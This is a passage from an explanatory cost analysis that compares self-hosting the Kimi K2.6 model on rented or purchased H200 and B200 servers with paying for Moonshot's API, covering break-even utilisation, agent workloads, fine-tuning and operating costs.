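| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | FP4 | 50 | $0.04 |

The two results of $0.04 are probably too low. SemiAnalysis warns that it counts only one of the two groups of chips when a setup uses separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers. It gives the same warning in its comparison for the result on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* gives a more conservative estimate of $0.10 for the B200 at 30 tokens a second.

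All these figures are based on what it costs a very large cloud company to own the chips, which is $1.22 an hour for an H200 and $1.73 for a B200. An ordinary customer renting at November's prices would pay about five times as much. At Spheron's rate, the H200 figure rises from 39 cents to $1.76.

The cost also depends on how the tester sets up the run:

- **Speed per user.** A chip reads the weights from memory once for each step and shares that work among all the users it is serving. With fewer users, each gets faster replies but bears more of the cost. On the B200, going from 30 to 150 tokens a second for each user raises the cost from $0.10 to $0.99.
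- **Number format.** The B200 can calculate directly in 4-bit floating point, which the H200 can't. At 40 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* measured $0.40 on the B200 with Moonshot's original INT4 weights and $0.15 with an NVFP4 copy.
- **Prompt length.** When the prompt was 1,000 tokens long instead of 8,000, the H200's cost rose to $0.73 per million at a similar speed, according to SemiAnalysis.

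The longer prompt has a lower cost per token in the last result because SemiAnalysis counts input and output together, and input is cheaper to process. In the 8,000-token test, eight of every nine tokens are input, which lowers the average. Dividing the same costs by output tokens alone gives $3.51 per million with the long prompt and $1.46 with the short one. Comparing SemiAnalysis's 39 cents with Moonshot's $4.00 for output would therefore make self-hosting look about nine times cheaper than it is.

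### Renting a server or paying for the API

The calculation below compares the rent of an eight-chip server with the price of the same tokens on Moonshot's API. It makes these assumptions:

- The month has 730 hours, and the customer pays Spheron's rate for H200s or the EconoTimes rate for B200s.
- The servers run at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured in May for 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. Each user gets 29 tokens a second on the H200s and 47 on the B200s.
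- The H200s use the INT4 weights and the B200s the NVFP4 copy.
- Nothing comes from the cache, so input costs $0.95 and output $4.00 on the API. With eight input tokens for each output token, that averages $1.29 per million.
- Staff time costs nothing.

| | Eight H200s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the month | $32,200 | $55,600 |
| Tokens at full use | 20.8 billion | 67.3 billion |
| API price of those tokens | $26,900 | $86,800 |
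| API price at 10% use | $2,700 | $8,700 |
| Use needed to break even | 120% | 64% |

Renting the H200 server costs more than using the API, even at full use. Serving twice as many users at once would bring the cost almost level with the API's, but each user would get only 17 tokens a second. The B200 server costs about a third less than the API at full use. At 10% use, renting costs 12 times as much as the API with H200s and six times as much with B200s.

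A customer can avoid some of the idle cost by renting for 73 hours instead of the whole month. Eight H200s would then cost about $3,200, not far above the API's $2,700, but the jobs would have to wait until the server was running.

Self-hosting looks better for agent workloads. NVIDIA tested K2.6 on agent requests with a median of 64,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, with 90% of the input coming from the cache. Each H200 generated 66.5 tokens a second and each B200 166.5. If the medians are treated as averages, each request would cost about 1.7 cents on Moonshot's API. At that price, the requests that eight H200s could handle in a month at full use would cost about $59,000, and those that eight B200s could handle would cost about $148,000. The H200 server would break even with the API at about 55% use and the B200 server at about 38%. More than half of the API bill is for cached input,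 which takes a server little computation to process.

These results depend on good tuning. The cloud company Lambda measured 7,046 tokens a second when running Moonshot's original weights on a server with eight B200s, well under a third of the speed assumed above. At November's rent, that comes to $3.00 per million tokens, about twice the API price for the same mix of input and output.

Buying a server is cheaper than renting one if it stays busy for years. A $370,000 H200 server costs about $7,700 a month over four years, before electricity, cooling, repairs and interest. On that basis, it could cost less than the API at around 29% use, but it would cost more at 10%.

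Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells K2.6 close to cost. SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that a large host with its own chips could make a good profit at the same prices, since $1.29 is more than three times the H200's 39 cents. Neither firm has Moonshot's accounts, and Moonshot may pay more for its chips than an American cloud company.

For one programmer, running the weights on a rented H200 server costs far more than using Moonshot's service. A month's rent for the server would buy about 43,000 of the 50-turn coding sessions from Moonshot.

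### Other reasons to run it, and other costs

A company that runs K2.6 in its own building doesn't have to send its prompts to anyone else. A hospital or defence contractor may care more about that than about the price. A rented server gives less protection because someone else owns the machine.

Self-hosting also lets a company use its own fine-tuned version. Moonshot's guide describes training a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, on a computer with two RTX 4090 graphics cards and about 2 TB of RAM. The computer processed 44.55 tokens a second, so training on a million tokens would take more than six hours. This hardware is cheap for fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model, but it is too slow for large datasets.

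The company can also keep the model for as long as it likes. Hosts began dropping K2.6 five months after its release, and a business that has spent months testing its software with one model may not want to start again with another. After Moonshot's planned withdrawal, the API prices in the calculation will be useful to such a business only if a host still offers similar ones. Novita's lower rates would cut the API bill for the 8,000-token job by about 16%, making self-hosting harder to justify on cost.

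Someone also has to install updates, deal with failures and check that the deployment gives correct answers. If this takes an engineer 40 hours a month at $100 an hour, it adds $4,000 a month, or an eighth of the H200 rent. Moonshot recommended vLLM 0.19.1 at release, but some of the faster setups in vLLM's current recipe require version 0.25.0. A company that can't tolerate an outage needs a second server, which doubles the rent and leaves more capacity idle.
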